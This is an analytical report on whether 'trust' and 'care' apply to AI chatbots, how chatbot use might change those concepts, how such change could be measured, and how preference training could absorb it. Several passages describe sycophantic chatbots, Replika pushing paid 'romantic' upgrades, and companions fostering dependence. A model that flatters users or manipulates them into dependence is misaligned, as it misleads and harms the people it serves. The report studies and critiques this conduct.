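Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, argues that AI is not that kind of thing. He was responding to a European Commission expert group, which wanted AI technology itself to be trustworthy, as well as the people and organisations behind it. Ryan compares three accounts of trust:

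- If trust is only a prediction that someone will do something, AI qualifies, but Ryan says this is just reliance under another name.
- If trust requires goodwill, AI fails, because the thought that someone is counting on it can't move it.
- If trust requires someone who can answer for a breach, AI fails again, because it can't take moral responsibility for what it does.

He concludes that people can rely on AI but can't trust it. One of his examples comes from the philosopher Herman Tavani, who imagines a self-driving car with a robot chauffeur. Tavani's wife urgently needs to get to hospital, and the robot refuses to drive through a red light. He says he would feel let down, but admits it would be unfair to accuse the robot of betraying him.

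The widow expects goodwill from the chatbot and makes herself vulnerable because of it, so she has the attitude that people call trust. Her mistake, if she is making one, is therefore not a category mistake, as it is often called, which means applying a word to the wrong sort of thing, as in asking what colour Tuesday is. Baier's later lecture *Trust* adds that trust has a special feel, which people notice most when it is missing, and the widow may well have that too. If the chatbot has no goodwill, her trust is real but misplaced, as it would be if she confided in a con man. Ryan himself uses the phrase "misplaced trust" for such cases. She would then need to correct her belief about chatbots, but her concept of trust could stay the same.

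Someone who knows that a chatbot has no goodwill might still say she trusts it. She might mean only that it works, or she might have come to use "trust" more broadly. Her explanation may not settle which. *Relational Dissonance in Human-AI Interactions* (Gulay, Picco and colleagues, 2025) found, in workshops with 22 researchers, that the way people described AI often differed from the way they dealt with it.

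Ryan's argument also depends on the factual claim that AI doesn't feel anything about the people who rely on it. He was writing about systems built for narrow tasks. If a chatbot had such feelings, the argument from goodwill would no longer apply to it, although the argument from responsibility might.

### Trusting the makers or trusting the function

One way to defend the widow's sentence is to say that she really trusts the people behind the chatbot. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* treats "trusting AI" as a metaphor for trusting those who design or use it. Ryan similarly says that eBay users rely on its algorithms but trust the company to protect them from scams. This reading rightly places responsibility on people. If the chatbot's owner sold the widow's conversations, she would have good reason to feel betrayed and would know to blame the owner.

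That doesn't describe her evenings well, though. She may not know the company's name, and she could distrust the company completely and still tell the chatbot things she tells nobody else. The company may not deserve her trust either. *Before and beyond trust*, a paper on medical AI, points out that companies still ask the public for trust after people have repeatedly explained why they have none. Baier thought most people can't accept the invitation "Trust me!" at will.

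Baier's shopkeeper example suggests, more modestly, that the widow can rely on the company's wish to keep her as a customer, and perhaps trust it not to harm her when avoiding harm costs it little. She has much less reason to rely on it or trust it if her good ever conflicts with its profits.

According to *Beyond the algorithm*, the philosophers Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp instead define trustworthiness as a strong disposition to meet one's obligations. Goodwill can make someone more trustworthy but isn't necessary. An artefact's obligations come from its functions, meaning what its designers intended it to do and what it has a history of doing successfully. If the widow's chatbot was meant to comfort people and has a record of doing so, she is right to call it trustworthy by this definition.

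But its function may not be what she thinks. Suppose the designers built it mainly to keep people subscribing, and it has stayed on the market because it does. It could then perform both functions perfectly while making her lonelier. To rule this out, we would have to add that the function must serve the user. That requirement brings back something like goodwill, this time in the designers, so the functional account depends partly on the account about makers.

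Integrity may offer a better reason to extend the word "trust" to machines. *Technology and moral change* (Danaher and Sætra, 2022) separates trust based on benevolence from trust based on integrity, which means keeping to principles such as honesty. Even between people, well-meant lies tend to increase trust in someone's benevolence and reduce trust in their integrity. Danaher and Sætra suggest that people might expect a kind of integrity from a machine that follows a set of ethical principles. The widow could check for this to some extent by seeing whether the chatbot admits what it doesn't know and gives her the same facts when she is upset. This is more than people expect of a clock, and it doesn't require the chatbot to feel anything, but it does require the chatbot's owner not to change the principles.

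### Care as work and care as concern

"Care" is harder, because people already use the word for both a kind of work and a kind of concern. Berenice Fisher and the political theorist Joan Tronto defined care broadly, as everything people do to maintain, continue and repair their world so that they can live in it as well as possible. In *Moral Boundaries* (1993), Tronto divided care into four stages, each with its own virtue. Someone notices a need (attentiveness), takes it on (responsibility), does the work (competence), and pays attention to how the other person receives it (responsiveness). Virginia Held, in *The Ethics of Care* (2006), agrees that care is work but puts more weight on motive, so for her a caring person has good intentions and also does the work well.

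The widow's chatbot does well on three of Tronto's stages, at least if we judge by behaviour. It notices the missed dinner, comforts her skilfully, and tries something else when she says it isn't helping. It does much worse on responsibility. If she didn't answer for three days, a neighbour who had taken on her care would knock on the door, and people would blame him if he didn't. Nobody could sensibly blame the chatbot. Its owner could have it alert her daughter, but then the daughter would be the one taking responsibility, partly through the chatbot.

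So on Tronto's account, the chatbot can contribute to the widow's care without being her carer. On Held's account, it also lacks the motive that care requires, however well it comforts her.

Sherry Turkle, who has studied people's relationships with computers for decades at MIT, calls what chatbots offer "pretend empathy". She accepts that simulated thinking may count as thinking but says simulated feeling is never feeling. A machine that has never lost anyone doesn't know what a widow is going through. Drawing on the ethics of care, Monti, Grünloh and Worthington (2026) argue that people recognise need in others partly because they are vulnerable themselves, and that a chatbot lacks this vulnerability. They also argue that inviting someone to confide in a chatbot, which can't reciprocate, harms her dignity.

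If the chatbot has no feelings, Turkle is right about what it lacks. But "pretend" suggests that it has fooled someone, and the widow may know what she is talking to. The dispute over robot pets in care homes is largely about the same issue. The claim about dignity is harder to accept, because a diary can't reciprocate either, and writing in one doesn't demean anybody.

Monti and colleagues could answer that a diary doesn't promise to care. Replika's homepage advertised "The AI companion who cares", and when the three researchers tried the app for about two weeks in 2023, it kept offering a relationship it couldn't deliver. One of them chose to receive a friendly selfie but got a blurred "romantic" one and a prompt to pay for an upgrade. Their complaint is convincing against that kind of product but much weaker against the widow's chatbot, as long as nobody has told her that it cares.

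### What can anyone observe in a friend?

John Danaher, a legal philosopher in Galway, defended robot friendship in a 2019 paper. He argues that nobody can look inside another person, so we judge whether people care about us by how they behave. A widow believes that her oldest friend wishes her well because the friend has acted that way for years. Danaher thinks the same evidence should be enough for a machine, so a robot that consistently acts as though it is benevolent probably is. He calls the general view "ethical behaviourism". Sætra, who has written with Danaher, takes the opposite view and treats even sophisticated robots as instruments, no different in principle from a garbage compressor.

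Danaher is right that the widow doesn't need certainty. But behaviour supports a belief only if it is more likely when the belief is true than when it is false. Developers train chatbots to produce kind replies, so she would probably see much the same replies whether or not the chatbot cared about her. If the replies are equally likely either way, even a thousand of them shouldn't change her confidence. Her friend's behaviour is better evidence, because few people would make inconvenient phone calls for twenty years to someone they didn't care about.

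Danaher could reply that parents also train children to say kind things. But the widow knows from her own case that people brought up like her often mean what they say. She has no similar experience from which to judge whether a chatbot does.

A text chatbot also doesn't behave much like a friend outside conversation. It can't drive the widow to hospital or stand next to her at the funeral. A future robot might meet Danaher's demanding standard, but her chatbot doesn't. Danaher also thinks robots could be friends in the lesser senses Aristotle recognised, based on pleasure or usefulness, even if they never wished anyone well. The chatbot is plausibly a friend in that sense, though probably not in the sense the widow had in mind.

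Lott and Hasselberger (2025) argue in *With Friends Like These* that a person can't be a friend to a chatbot, because friends care about each other's good for its own sake and a chatbot has no good of its own. They are answering some defenders of robot friendship who agree with them that software doesn't love anyone. The roboticist Kate Darling says people can care for things that can't care back to the same degree, as they do with pets. The bioethicist Nancy Jecker thinks one-way affection is enough for what she calls an "e-friendship". Lott and Hasselberger reply that a pet such as a dog does have a good of its own, since it can be hungry, frightened or thriving, while a chatbot has only the purposes people give it.

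One of the researchers who tried Replika began to feel sorry for it because it so often seemed confused, and eventually bought it some jeans. On one view, the researcher's sympathy was real, but the jeans did not benefit Replika.

This is a better answer to Darling and Jecker than Turkle's, because it doesn't depend on whether the widow minds being unloved. But it assumes that only living things can have a good of their own, which someone who takes the welfare of AI systems seriously would dispute. It is also an argument about friendship. A nurse can care for the widow without the widow doing anything for the nurse, so even if Lott and Hasselberger are right, they haven't shown that the chatbot can't care for her.

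### How the ventilator changed death

New technology has changed moral ideas before, and Danaher and Sætra describe two ways this happens. Technology can change people's options and the drawbacks of each, as when cheap contraception made extramarital sex less risky and weakened the taboo against it. It can also change how people see things, as when ultrasound images encourage people to think of a foetus as separate from its mother. In a later paper, *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change* (2023), they list changed expectations within relationships as a separate mechanism, which is the one that matters most for the widow's daughter and friends.

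Danaher and Sætra think truth and trust are both changing now. Digital tools make false information easier to produce and false beliefs easier to live with, so many people may put less effort into finding out what is true. Others may value truth more because it has become scarcer. Trust may change in a similar way. A visitor to an unfamiliar city who would once have asked a stranger for directions now follows a map on her phone. If reliance on machines replaces enough of these small acts of trust, people may come to think they can do without it. But choosing to trust a person when a machine was available would also become a stronger sign of respect. By the same reasoning, a friend's visit might mean more to the widow now that she can get comfort from a machine at any hour.

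Much of this is speculative, as Danaher and Sætra say of some of their examples. The visitor with the map has changed only whom she asks, and she may still mean the same thing by "trust". The history of brain death is a clearer example of a concept changing.

Until the twentieth century, doctors had little reason to ask whether death meant the loss of heartbeat or of brain function, because neither lasted long without the other. Mechanical ventilators changed this by keeping hearts beating in patients whose brains had permanently stopped working, as Clinton (2025) recounts in *Defining Death Anew*. Doctors had no generally accepted way to take a living patient off the machine. Surgeons had also begun transplanting organs, which did better if blood kept flowing until they were removed.

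Early in 1968, Henry Beecher of Harvard Medical School persuaded the dean to set up a committee on the problem, according to Harvard Gazette's *Harvard ethicist Robert Truog on why brain death remains controversial* (2018). The committee's report, Harvard Medical School's *A Definition of Irreversible Coma* (1968), proposed irreversible coma "as a new criterion for death". The first reason it gave was that these patients were a great burden on their families and on hospitals, and occupied beds that others needed. The signs to test for included a lack of brain stem reflexes, no unaided breathing and a flat reading of the brain's electrical activity.

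That May, surgeons in Virginia had taken the heart and kidneys of Bruce Tucker, a Black man who had suffered a brain haemorrhage in a fall. They operated about twenty hours after he arrived at the hospital, without his family's consent. The family sued for wrongful death, and in 1972 the surgeons won on the grounds that the state of Tucker's brain meant he was already dead when they operated. By then Kansas had passed the first law recognising brain death, at the request of a university transplant programme. A model law followed in 1981 and is now in force in 37 states.

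The arguments continued. The philosopher Robert Veatch thought that permanent loss of consciousness should count as death, even if the patient could still breathe. Richard Roelofs objected that a frog survives the loss of its brain tissue and that it was hard to see why people should be different. The 1981 law's drafters avoided such questions so that more states would adopt it. An attempt to revise the law began in 2020, but the commission responsible paused it indefinitely in 2023 because its working group couldn't agree.

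Hopster, Rueda and Hillenbrink (2025), in *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change*, use this history to argue that Danaher and Sætra leave out the role of concepts. The ventilator could keep a body going, but calling some of these patients dead let doctors justify switching off the machine or removing a heart. Hopster and colleagues add that people can resist change by sticking to the concepts they already have.

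The parallel with chatbots is fairly close. Ventilators made it possible for a heart to beat without a working brain, and chatbots make it possible to have an attentive conversation without a person paying attention. Roelofs also thought doctors could decide whether to treat brain death as death without settling whether it really is a kind of death. A local council might likewise have to decide whether a widow with a good chatbot still needs a weekly visitor, whatever philosophers conclude about machine care.

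However, there is less pressure to redefine care than there was to redefine death. Someone had to decide whether Tucker was dead before surgeons could take his heart, but the widow can keep talking to her chatbot for years without anyone deciding whether it cares.

### What the words are for

*Conceptualising conceptual resilience. A comparative approach* (Marchiori and Sta. Maria, 2026) offers a practical way to decide when a concept should change. On their account, technology disrupts a concept when it stops the concept from serving its purpose. People keep some concepts useful by holding them fixed and others by adapting them. Lawyers adapted liability, for example, by adding "strict liability", which requires no proof of carelessness, for cases such as damage done by someone's pet.

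We use the concept of care partly to identify who has someone looking out for them. If the council counted the chatbot as a carer, it could no longer tell from its records the difference between the widow and a woman whose sister comes round every evening. For that purpose, widening the concept to include chatbots would be a mistake even if they became kinder. If a doctor only wants to know what helps the widow sleep, counting the chatbot as part of her care does no harm and might be useful.

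"Trust" similarly marks where people are open to betrayal and whom they can hold to account. The widow's sentence is a reasonable extension of the word if she means that the chatbot keeps to honest principles and that somebody answers for it when it doesn't, but it is probably false if she means that the chatbot wishes her well. She could use "rely on" and "comfort" for most of what she gets from it, and so describe her evenings accurately without stretching "care" or "trust".

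### Companies that talk about care

The widow may not have chosen the words herself. In *AI companies are adopting 'care language'* (July 2026), Emmer De Albuquerque Green, Macaskill and Steffeney argue that technology companies are borrowing the moral authority of caregiving. The first works at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, and the other two run organisations concerned with care. They worry about "care-washing", in which a company sounds concerned about users' wellbeing while collecting their data and keeping them talking. They also worry that people who accept that technology can care will "quietly" lower their expectations of what care is, and that governments may give human carers even less support if they think AI can do the job.

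The worry about expectations is most relevant to the widow, and it is a prediction. Emmer De Albuquerque Green and colleagues cite no study in which people's idea of care has come to include less. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, users of a sycophantic AI were slightly less satisfied with other people, which may, if anything, be a sign of rising standards. Both changes could happen together. The widow might come to think that care doesn't need a person, and also that her daughter isn't patient enough to be good at it. Monti and colleagues expect something like the first change, suggesting that people who learn about friendship from bots may come to see a very limited kind of care as normal.

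The companies' examples also differ. OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* recommends helping displaced workers into care jobs. This proposal is about people caring for people, and it doesn't say that software cares. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, is closer to what the critics have in mind. It describes the character Anthropic wants its model, Claude, to have. As Emmer De Albuquerque Green and colleagues summarise it, this includes good personal values, genuine care, and attention to users' wellbeing, autonomy and dignity. The constitution allows Claude to provide emotional support while also helping the person find support elsewhere.

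This kind of language has some merit. Anthropic uses the constitution in training, so the words are partly instructions. Telling a model to care about the widow's long-term wellbeing may well produce better behaviour than telling it to keep her satisfied, whether or not the model can feel concern. A published promise also gives critics something specific to hold the company to. If a chatbot that supposedly attends to users' wellbeing made the widow feel guilty for logging off, she could point to the document. The critics accept that such language might also make the value of caregiving more visible.

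None of this does much to justify advertising a "companion who cares". If Replika's owner replaced the phrase with "software that we designed to comfort you", the widow would learn just as much about what the product does. The advertisement would no longer suggest that someone is there, a claim the company can't back up.

Emmer De Albuquerque Green and colleagues want minimum standards, independent oversight and a real say for carers and the people they look after. England had a chance to discuss this in public. Emmer De Albuquerque Green notes in *Who gets to define care in the age of AI?* that the Casey Commission planned to ask people in summer 2026 what adult social care is for and who should provide it. A useful standard for the widow's chatbot would specify who has to act when she stops answering.

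## How could a change in the concepts themselves be detected?

If people are lowering their expectations of care, as the critics of care language fear, an ordinary survey could miss it. Researchers usually look for change by asking the same question twice, such as "How supportive are your friends?" in 2026 and again in 2028. Comparing the answers works only if people mean the same thing by "supportive", and by "7 out of 10", both times. If they don't, the difference between the two scores isn't a reliable measure of how much support has changed.

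Psychologists call this problem response shift, meaning a change in how a person understands or uses a rating scale, so that earlier and later answers aren't comparable. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021) traces the term to a 1979 study of a programme designed to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, yet told interviewers that the programme had done them good. The researchers suspected that the programme had changed what participants counted as dogmatic.

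In 1999, Mirjam Sprangers and Carolyn Schwartz distinguished three forms of response shift in health research. Vanier and colleagues illustrate them with medical examples:

- Recalibration is a change in what the points on the scale stand for. Someone who rates their back pain at 5 out of 10 may rate the same pain at 3 after a bout of renal colic, because they now know what a 10 feels like.
- Reprioritisation is a change in how much each part of something matters. After a car crash causes permanent problems with movement, relationships may matter more to a person's quality of life than physical abilities do.
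- Reconceptualisation is a change in what counts at all. After a period of depression, someone may treat exhaustion as part of mental health, having once thought of it as purely physical.

Of the three forms, recalibration is closest to a change of standard and reconceptualisation to a change of concept. Specialists still disagree about whether the forms define response shift or explain how it happens, according to *Implications of the syntheses on definition, theory, and methods*, but they are useful labels either way.

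### The same friend, a different verdict

Suppose a woman scores her friend's support from 0 to 10, and her verdict on the friend is the support she gets minus the level she requires. In January she gets 6 and requires 5, so her verdict is +1 and she is pleased. In December her friend behaves the same and still scores 6, but she now requires 6.5, so her verdict is −0.5 and she feels slightly let down.

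| What changed | Friend's support | Level she requires | Her verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only her standard | 6, then 6 | 5, then 6.5 | +1, then −0.5 |
| Only her friend | 6, then 4.5 | 5, then 5 | +1, then −0.5 |
| Both rose | 6, then 7.5 | 5, then 6.5 | +1, then +1 |
| Both fell | 6, then 4.5 | 5, then 3.5 | +1, then +1 |

A survey that recorded only her verdict would give the same result whether her standard had risen or her friend had become less supportive. Such a survey would also miss a change if friends became less attentive and people came to require less of them, because satisfaction would stay level. This is roughly what the critics of care language worry about.

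Asking about support instead of satisfaction doesn't solve the problem, because the woman still has to decide what support consists of. Suppose she would give her friend 8 for honesty and 4 for patience. If she weights the two equally, she rates the friend's support 6. If a year of using patient chatbots leads her to give patience three quarters of the weight, the rating is 5. If she stops counting honesty as support, it is 4.

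Response shift seems to be common among patients, but it is usually small. *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* (Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 150 studies, of which 130 detected response shift. Each study had many chances to detect it, since the studies examined an average of about 32 possible effects each, and only 16% of all those effects showed a response shift. Median recalibration effects were mostly between 0.2 and 0.3 standard deviations, and those for reprioritisation and reconceptualisation rarely exceeded 0.15.

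Satisfaction fell by about 0.2 standard deviations among users of sycophantic AI, so a recalibration of ordinary size would be enough to explain the drop. But the studies in the review followed patients, many of them seriously ill, and three weeks with a chatbot is a much milder experience.

### When something becomes rare

People's judgments can also shift without any dramatic experience. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed 21 Harvard students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers made blue dots rarer for some of the students, who then began to call dots blue that they had earlier said were not. The judgments of students who saw a steady mix of colours didn't change.

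The effect persisted when the researchers told students that blue dots would become rarer, and even when they paid students to be consistent. It also appeared with more complicated categories. In an experiment with 48 students, the half who saw threatening faces become rare began to see neutral faces as threatening. Another 84 students acted as an ethics committee and judged proposals for experiments. For half of them, clearly unethical proposals fell from a third of the total to about 4%, and these students rejected more of the ambiguous proposals, such as a plan to give people a plant that causes itching and tell them it relieves itching.

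In one experiment, Levari and colleagues made blue dots more common for some students, and those students' idea of blue narrowed. This is probably the closest match to chatbot use, which makes patient replies more common in a user's day. If the same process applies, heavy users should become choosier about what they call patient. Curt replies would also make up a smaller share of what they hear, so they should start to see curtness in milder remarks. For example, a friend's "just talk to him" that once seemed brisk but kind might now seem dismissive.

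The prediction for trust depends on which failures become rarer. A chatbot doesn't gossip about a user to her friends, so a friend's small indiscretion might begin to look like a betrayal. But chatbots do make confident mistakes, and someone who sees a lot of them might become more tolerant of such mistakes, including from friends.

There are good reasons to doubt that the effect would carry over to friendships. The students made hundreds of judgments in one sitting, and most of the experiments showed each dot or face for only half a second. People judge their friends slowly and know a lot about them. They also discuss their judgments, so if someone complains about a friend's curt text, everyone else may say it was fine. Albrecht and Spektor's *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* cites findings that suggest social context shapes the effect.

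The closest test with a social concept gave only modest support. Speerforck, Jürgensen and colleagues (2024), in *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness*, asked 138 students whether each of 240 descriptions was part of a mental illness. One ambiguous description was of someone who "has few social contacts and tends to withdraw". Students who saw clear cases become rarer applied the label more widely. The effect was small, and the researchers estimate that a study like theirs had only about a 65% chance of detecting it. They call any generalisation speculative.

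The prediction also depends on people judging chatbots and friends on the same scale. The dots all belonged to a single series, but a person may judge ChatGPT's replies separately from a friend's. If so, even a thousand patient replies from ChatGPT might not change what she considers patient in a friend.

What Levari and colleagues call concept change is closer to what this report calls a change of standard. The students still judged whether a dot was blue by its colour, and only moved the line between blue and purple. A change of concept would be more like judging by the dot's size.

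### Keeping the behaviour fixed

Researchers could write a set of short stories and ask people at different times how caring each character is, whether what the character does counts as care at all, and why. The stories might include a nurse who dislikes his patient, a brother who worries from far away, a friend who answers an anxious message the next day, and a chatbot that comforts a widow. Because the stories stay the same, a change in people's answers can't come from the characters behaving differently.

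*Development and validation of the Harm Concept Breadth Scale* offers a possible model, a scale that measures how broadly a person applies harm-related concepts. The scale builds on the work of psychologist Nick Haslam, who noticed that concepts such as bullying and trauma had expanded to cover new kinds of cases and milder ones. Someone who starts to call the chatbot's replies care has extended the concept to a new kind of case. Starting to call the friend's next-day answer neglect extends that concept to a milder case, which looks more like a higher standard.

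Researchers should ask both the original groups and new ones to judge the same stories. If 20-year-olds in 2036 judge the stories differently from 20-year-olds in 2026, the difference can't be due to age. If the 2026 group's own judgments have changed by 2036, age may be the cause, so researchers would need to compare that group with people who were already 30 in 2026. Because much besides chatbots will also have changed in ten years, linking the change to chatbots would take a trial that assigns their use at random, or at least a careful comparison of heavier and lighter users.

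Vignettes can also go out of date. If instant replies become normal among friends, waiting until the next day to reply may really be colder in 2036 than it was in 2026, even if the vignette's wording stays the same. Asking people to explain their answers would help to detect this.

### Asking people to rate the past again

Another method is to ask people at the end of a study to rate how things were at the start. *Patient-Reported Outcomes Measurement in Radiation Oncology* gives the example of Bill, who rated his pain at 8 before radiotherapy and 5 afterwards. Looking back, he decided the 8 should have been a 6. On the scale he uses now, his pain improved by one point, not three.

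The woman could do the same for her friend. If she rated her friend's support 7 in January and 5 in December, but in December thinks January deserved a 5.5, most of the apparent decline is recalibration.

Memory is the main weakness of this method. Vanier and colleagues describe a theory that people estimate how things were by starting from how things are now and adjusting for how much they think things have changed. A woman who is sure that her friend never changes would give the friend the same score for January as for December, whatever the friend was like in January.

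Ordinary variation in people's answers can mislead researchers too. *Item response theory and factor analysis* reports a study of 381 breast cancer patients who re-rated their earlier quality of life after six months. Their answers showed significant recalibration on 11 of 22 aspects. Patients with a high quality of life tended to rate their earlier state slightly worse than they had at the time, and those with a low quality of life did the reverse. Some of this could be chance, since people who happen to give an extreme answer once usually give a less extreme one the next time.

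Conceptual change is easier to study in friendship than in pain, because much of a friend's support now arrives in writing. Researchers could ask participants to save a few messages in January, rate them, and rate them again in December, so that nobody has to remember what the friend said. Participants might still be influenced by what happened in between. A message that led to a quarrel, for example, could look worse in December even if the participant's concept of care hadn't changed. Including messages written by strangers would help check for this, because participants wouldn't know what happened afterwards.

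### Whether the questions still belong together

Vignettes and re-rating are best at detecting changes of standard. To detect a change of concept, researchers can look at how people's answers to different questions relate to each other. A questionnaire about friends might ask how patient a friend is and whether they worry about you, turn up when it is inconvenient, and tell you when you are wrong. If people see all of these as parts of care, friends who score highly on one will tend to score highly on the others. Researchers can then estimate how strongly each answer reflects an underlying judgment of how caring the friend is.

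Sawatzky and colleagues describe how researchers interpret changes in this pattern. If honesty reflects the overall judgment less strongly than before, they take this as reprioritisation. If the connection disappears, they take it as reconceptualisation. If answers about honesty shift up or down while the overall judgment stays the same, they take it as recalibration.

This method could show that people had stopped thinking of honest criticism as a form of care, even if none of them had noticed. But the pattern could also change because friends behaved differently. If kind people stopped criticising their friends and only unkind people carried on, honest criticism would no longer go with care, although people might still mean the same thing by "care".

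Interviews can help separate these explanations, though not always neatly. *Response shifting*, a review of 14 qualitative studies of patients, reports that reconceptualisation often occurred together with reprioritisation. For example, someone who comes to value patience much more than honesty may stop thinking of honesty as care, with no clear moment when the concept changed.

### How people use the words

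Researchers can also study concepts by tracking how words are used in large collections of text. *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* describes an analysis of about 800,000 abstracts of psychology articles from 1970 to 2018. Over that period, the word "addiction" became less associated with substances and more with behaviours such as gaming. A similar analysis of "care" could examine whether people increasingly apply the word to software, and whether it appears more often near words like "available" and less often near those like "worry".

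It would help to know the ages of the people using the words. PsyPost's *Researchers fed 7.9 million speeches into AI* describes a study of speeches in the US Congress from 1873 to 2010. Because the researchers knew each speaker's age, they could study whether individuals changed how they used a word or younger speakers brought in the new meaning. A change in the meaning of "care" could appear within a few years if adults who use chatbots start to use the word differently, but it could take decades if only children who grow up with chatbots do.

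Text is becoming harder to use as evidence of conceptual change because chatbots now write so much of it. A rise in sentences like "I'm here for you" on the internet might show only that companies have trained their chatbots to write them. Private diaries or recorded conversations would be better evidence but are much harder to collect. People also use words loosely, so a new phrase doesn't always indicate a new concept.

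### A baseline for what people expect

All of these tests need a baseline, and one already exists for what people expect of each other. By 2021, the year before ChatGPT was released, psychologists had asked Americans how far different human relationships should involve care, exchange of favours, authority and sex. They expected siblings, for example, to look after each other without keeping count of favours, and expected more authority and less care between a boss and an employee. These expectations predicted how wrong a separate group would find a particular act in a particular relationship.

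Some psychologists and ethicists have since proposed asking the same questions about AI. They would ask how important it is for a human teacher or an AI teacher to encourage a student, and what the student owes the teacher in each case. They would repeat the questions over time and in different cultures. They raise the possibility that people will come to expect relationships with other humans in which only one person's needs count.

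The answers about humans are the most relevant to whether AI is changing human care. If people in 2031 considered it more important for friends to support each other than people in 2021 did, their standard for friends would have risen. If they considered it less important to support their friends in return, that would be a sign of the one-way relationships.

The proposal is less suited to detecting a change in concepts. The researchers would first give participants definitions and examples of care and the other functions, so that everyone applied the same ideas. This is sensible for comparing a human teacher with an AI one, but it would hide any change in what participants mean by care. The researchers could largely solve this by asking participants to list what a caring friend does, and only then showing them the definitions.

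### How users describe AI now

The survey of AI companion users by the Imagining the Digital Future Center at Elon University shows how much people's answers depend on the wording of a question. The 1,000 participants answered three questions about friendship in the same week of May 2026.

| Question | Answer that suggests friendship | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How would you describe your relationship with AI? | "Somewhat like a friend or confidante" | 17% |
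| Do you consider AI to be a friend? | Yes | 31% |
| Do you think of your interactions with AI as a kind of friendship? | Strongly or somewhat agree | 42% |

Someone who compared the 17% with a 42% from a later survey might conclude that the idea of friendship had expanded greatly, when only the question had changed. The gap also suggests that many people haven't decided what to call these conversations. When asked to describe the relationship, 45% chose "just a tool" and 38% said it was mostly a tool, with some friendly conversations. When asked directly about friendship, 15% said the answer was more complicated than yes or no.

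Among the heaviest users, 29% described AI as somewhat like a friend or confidante, compared with about 10% of the others. Heavy use may have changed their idea of friendship, or they may have had a broader idea of it to begin with. They may also have found AI friendlier because they used it for more personal things.

Participants' own written explanations are more useful for studying concepts, because some of them include criteria. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's collection, one person calls AI a friend because it understands them, advises them and helps with job applications. Another thinks of friendship as something "I can only have with humans", and a third rules out AI because it isn't a living being. The first person judges a friend by behavior, while the other two require a friend to be a certain kind of being. The person who called AI "my only real buddy that won't betray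 me" seems to trust it because it won't betray them, but on Baier's account we can trust only something that could betray us.

If the Center asked the same question every year and sorted the reasons people gave, it could see whether more people were judging friends by what they do. So far there is only one survey, and the question was optional, so the reasons can't show a trend or how common each view is.

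### Do children have a new category?

Children might be the first to develop new concepts, because they meet talking machines while still learning what "care" and "trust" mean. In a 2012 study, the psychologist Peter Kahn and his colleagues had 90 children aged 9, 12 and 15 spend 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot that an operator secretly controlled. At the end, an experimenter put Robovie in a closet while it objected that this wasn't fair.

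Most of the children said afterwards that Robovie had feelings, could be a friend, and could be trusted with secrets. They thought it deserved fair treatment but shouldn't have a vote, and that people could buy and sell it. Over a third wouldn't call it alive or not alive, and described it as something in between. Kahn and his colleagues suggest that such robots may belong to a new category, neither living thing nor object.

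The combination of answers is the best evidence for this, because hardly anything else can be both a friend and for sale. A pet can, which may be why the children accepted the combination easily. But "in between" could also mean that a child wasn't sure. If the category is real, the same children should give much the same answers a month later and apply them to other robots. The 15-year-olds were also less inclined than the younger children to see Robovie as a social being with feelings, so some children may grow out of the idea.

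A separate category for machines might protect children's ideas about people. A child who thinks "robot friends" and "human friends" are different kinds of thing has less reason to expect a classmate to be as patient as a robot. The study didn't test this, because it asked children about the robot, not about what they expected of each other. A human operator also supplied some of Robovie's conversation, and the children met the robot only once.

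### The missing test

No published study seems to have directly tested whether using AI changes the criteria people use to decide what counts as care or trust. The trials described earlier measured loneliness, satisfaction and whom people would turn to. The Elon survey and the Robovie study recorded how people classified machines at a single point in time.

Such a test would need many people but no new methods. Health researchers find changes in concepts of 0.15 standard deviations or less. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change of about that size, a study would need at least 700 people in each of two groups. The French trial of personal AI conversations had more than 12,000 participants. Its researchers could have added the stories of the nurse and the brother to their surveys, which would have taken each person another minute or two. However, 28 days may be too short for anyone's idea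 of care to change.

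## What goes wrong when AI learns preferences from people it changes?

Developers already train chatbots on people's judgments, without knowing whether people's idea of care has changed. In the example of the quarrel with the boyfriend, a developer has four main ways to learn whether people want reply A, which takes the user's side, or reply B, which asks how the boyfriend might see it. A change in people's idea of care can affect all four.

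Before releasing a chatbot, developers pay people to compare its replies. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the usual method treats these raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise. But if using an agreeable chatbot outside work has taught raters that a supportive person takes their side, they will probably judge the replies by that standard.

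Users rate a chatbot after its release by pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. By then, it may already have influenced them.

Continued use is a less direct signal. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists "usage patterns" among what the company compares when it tests a new version on a small group of users. But people may return to a chatbot because it helps them or because they have lost the habit of confiding in anyone else, and a count of returning users doesn't show which. In their essay on emotional dependence, Shi and colleagues compare AI to a colleague who responds warmly to one confession and gradually crowds out other confidants. They add that AI's business model strengthens this path dependence.

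An assistant with memory can adapt to a user without being retrained. If a user complains in March about being questioned, it can stop asking questions in April. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that such assistants could make people feel understood with little effort, even without open flattery.

### A better answer or a changed rater?

The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that a rater chooses reply A over reply B as 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r is a reply's score. The developer looks for the scores that make the raters' actual choices most likely, which means minimising a total penalty, where each comparison adds log(1 + e^−(r_chosen − r_rejected)). A comparison adds 0.13 if the chosen reply scores two points higher than the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores two points lower.

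Each comparison consists of a message, a chosen reply and a rejected reply. The formula has no term for who chose or when. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) states the underlying assumption that every reply has one fixed value and choices vary only because of raters' individual biases. Biases that differ at random largely cancel out over thousands of comparisons, but a bias that many raters have come to share ends up in the reply's score.

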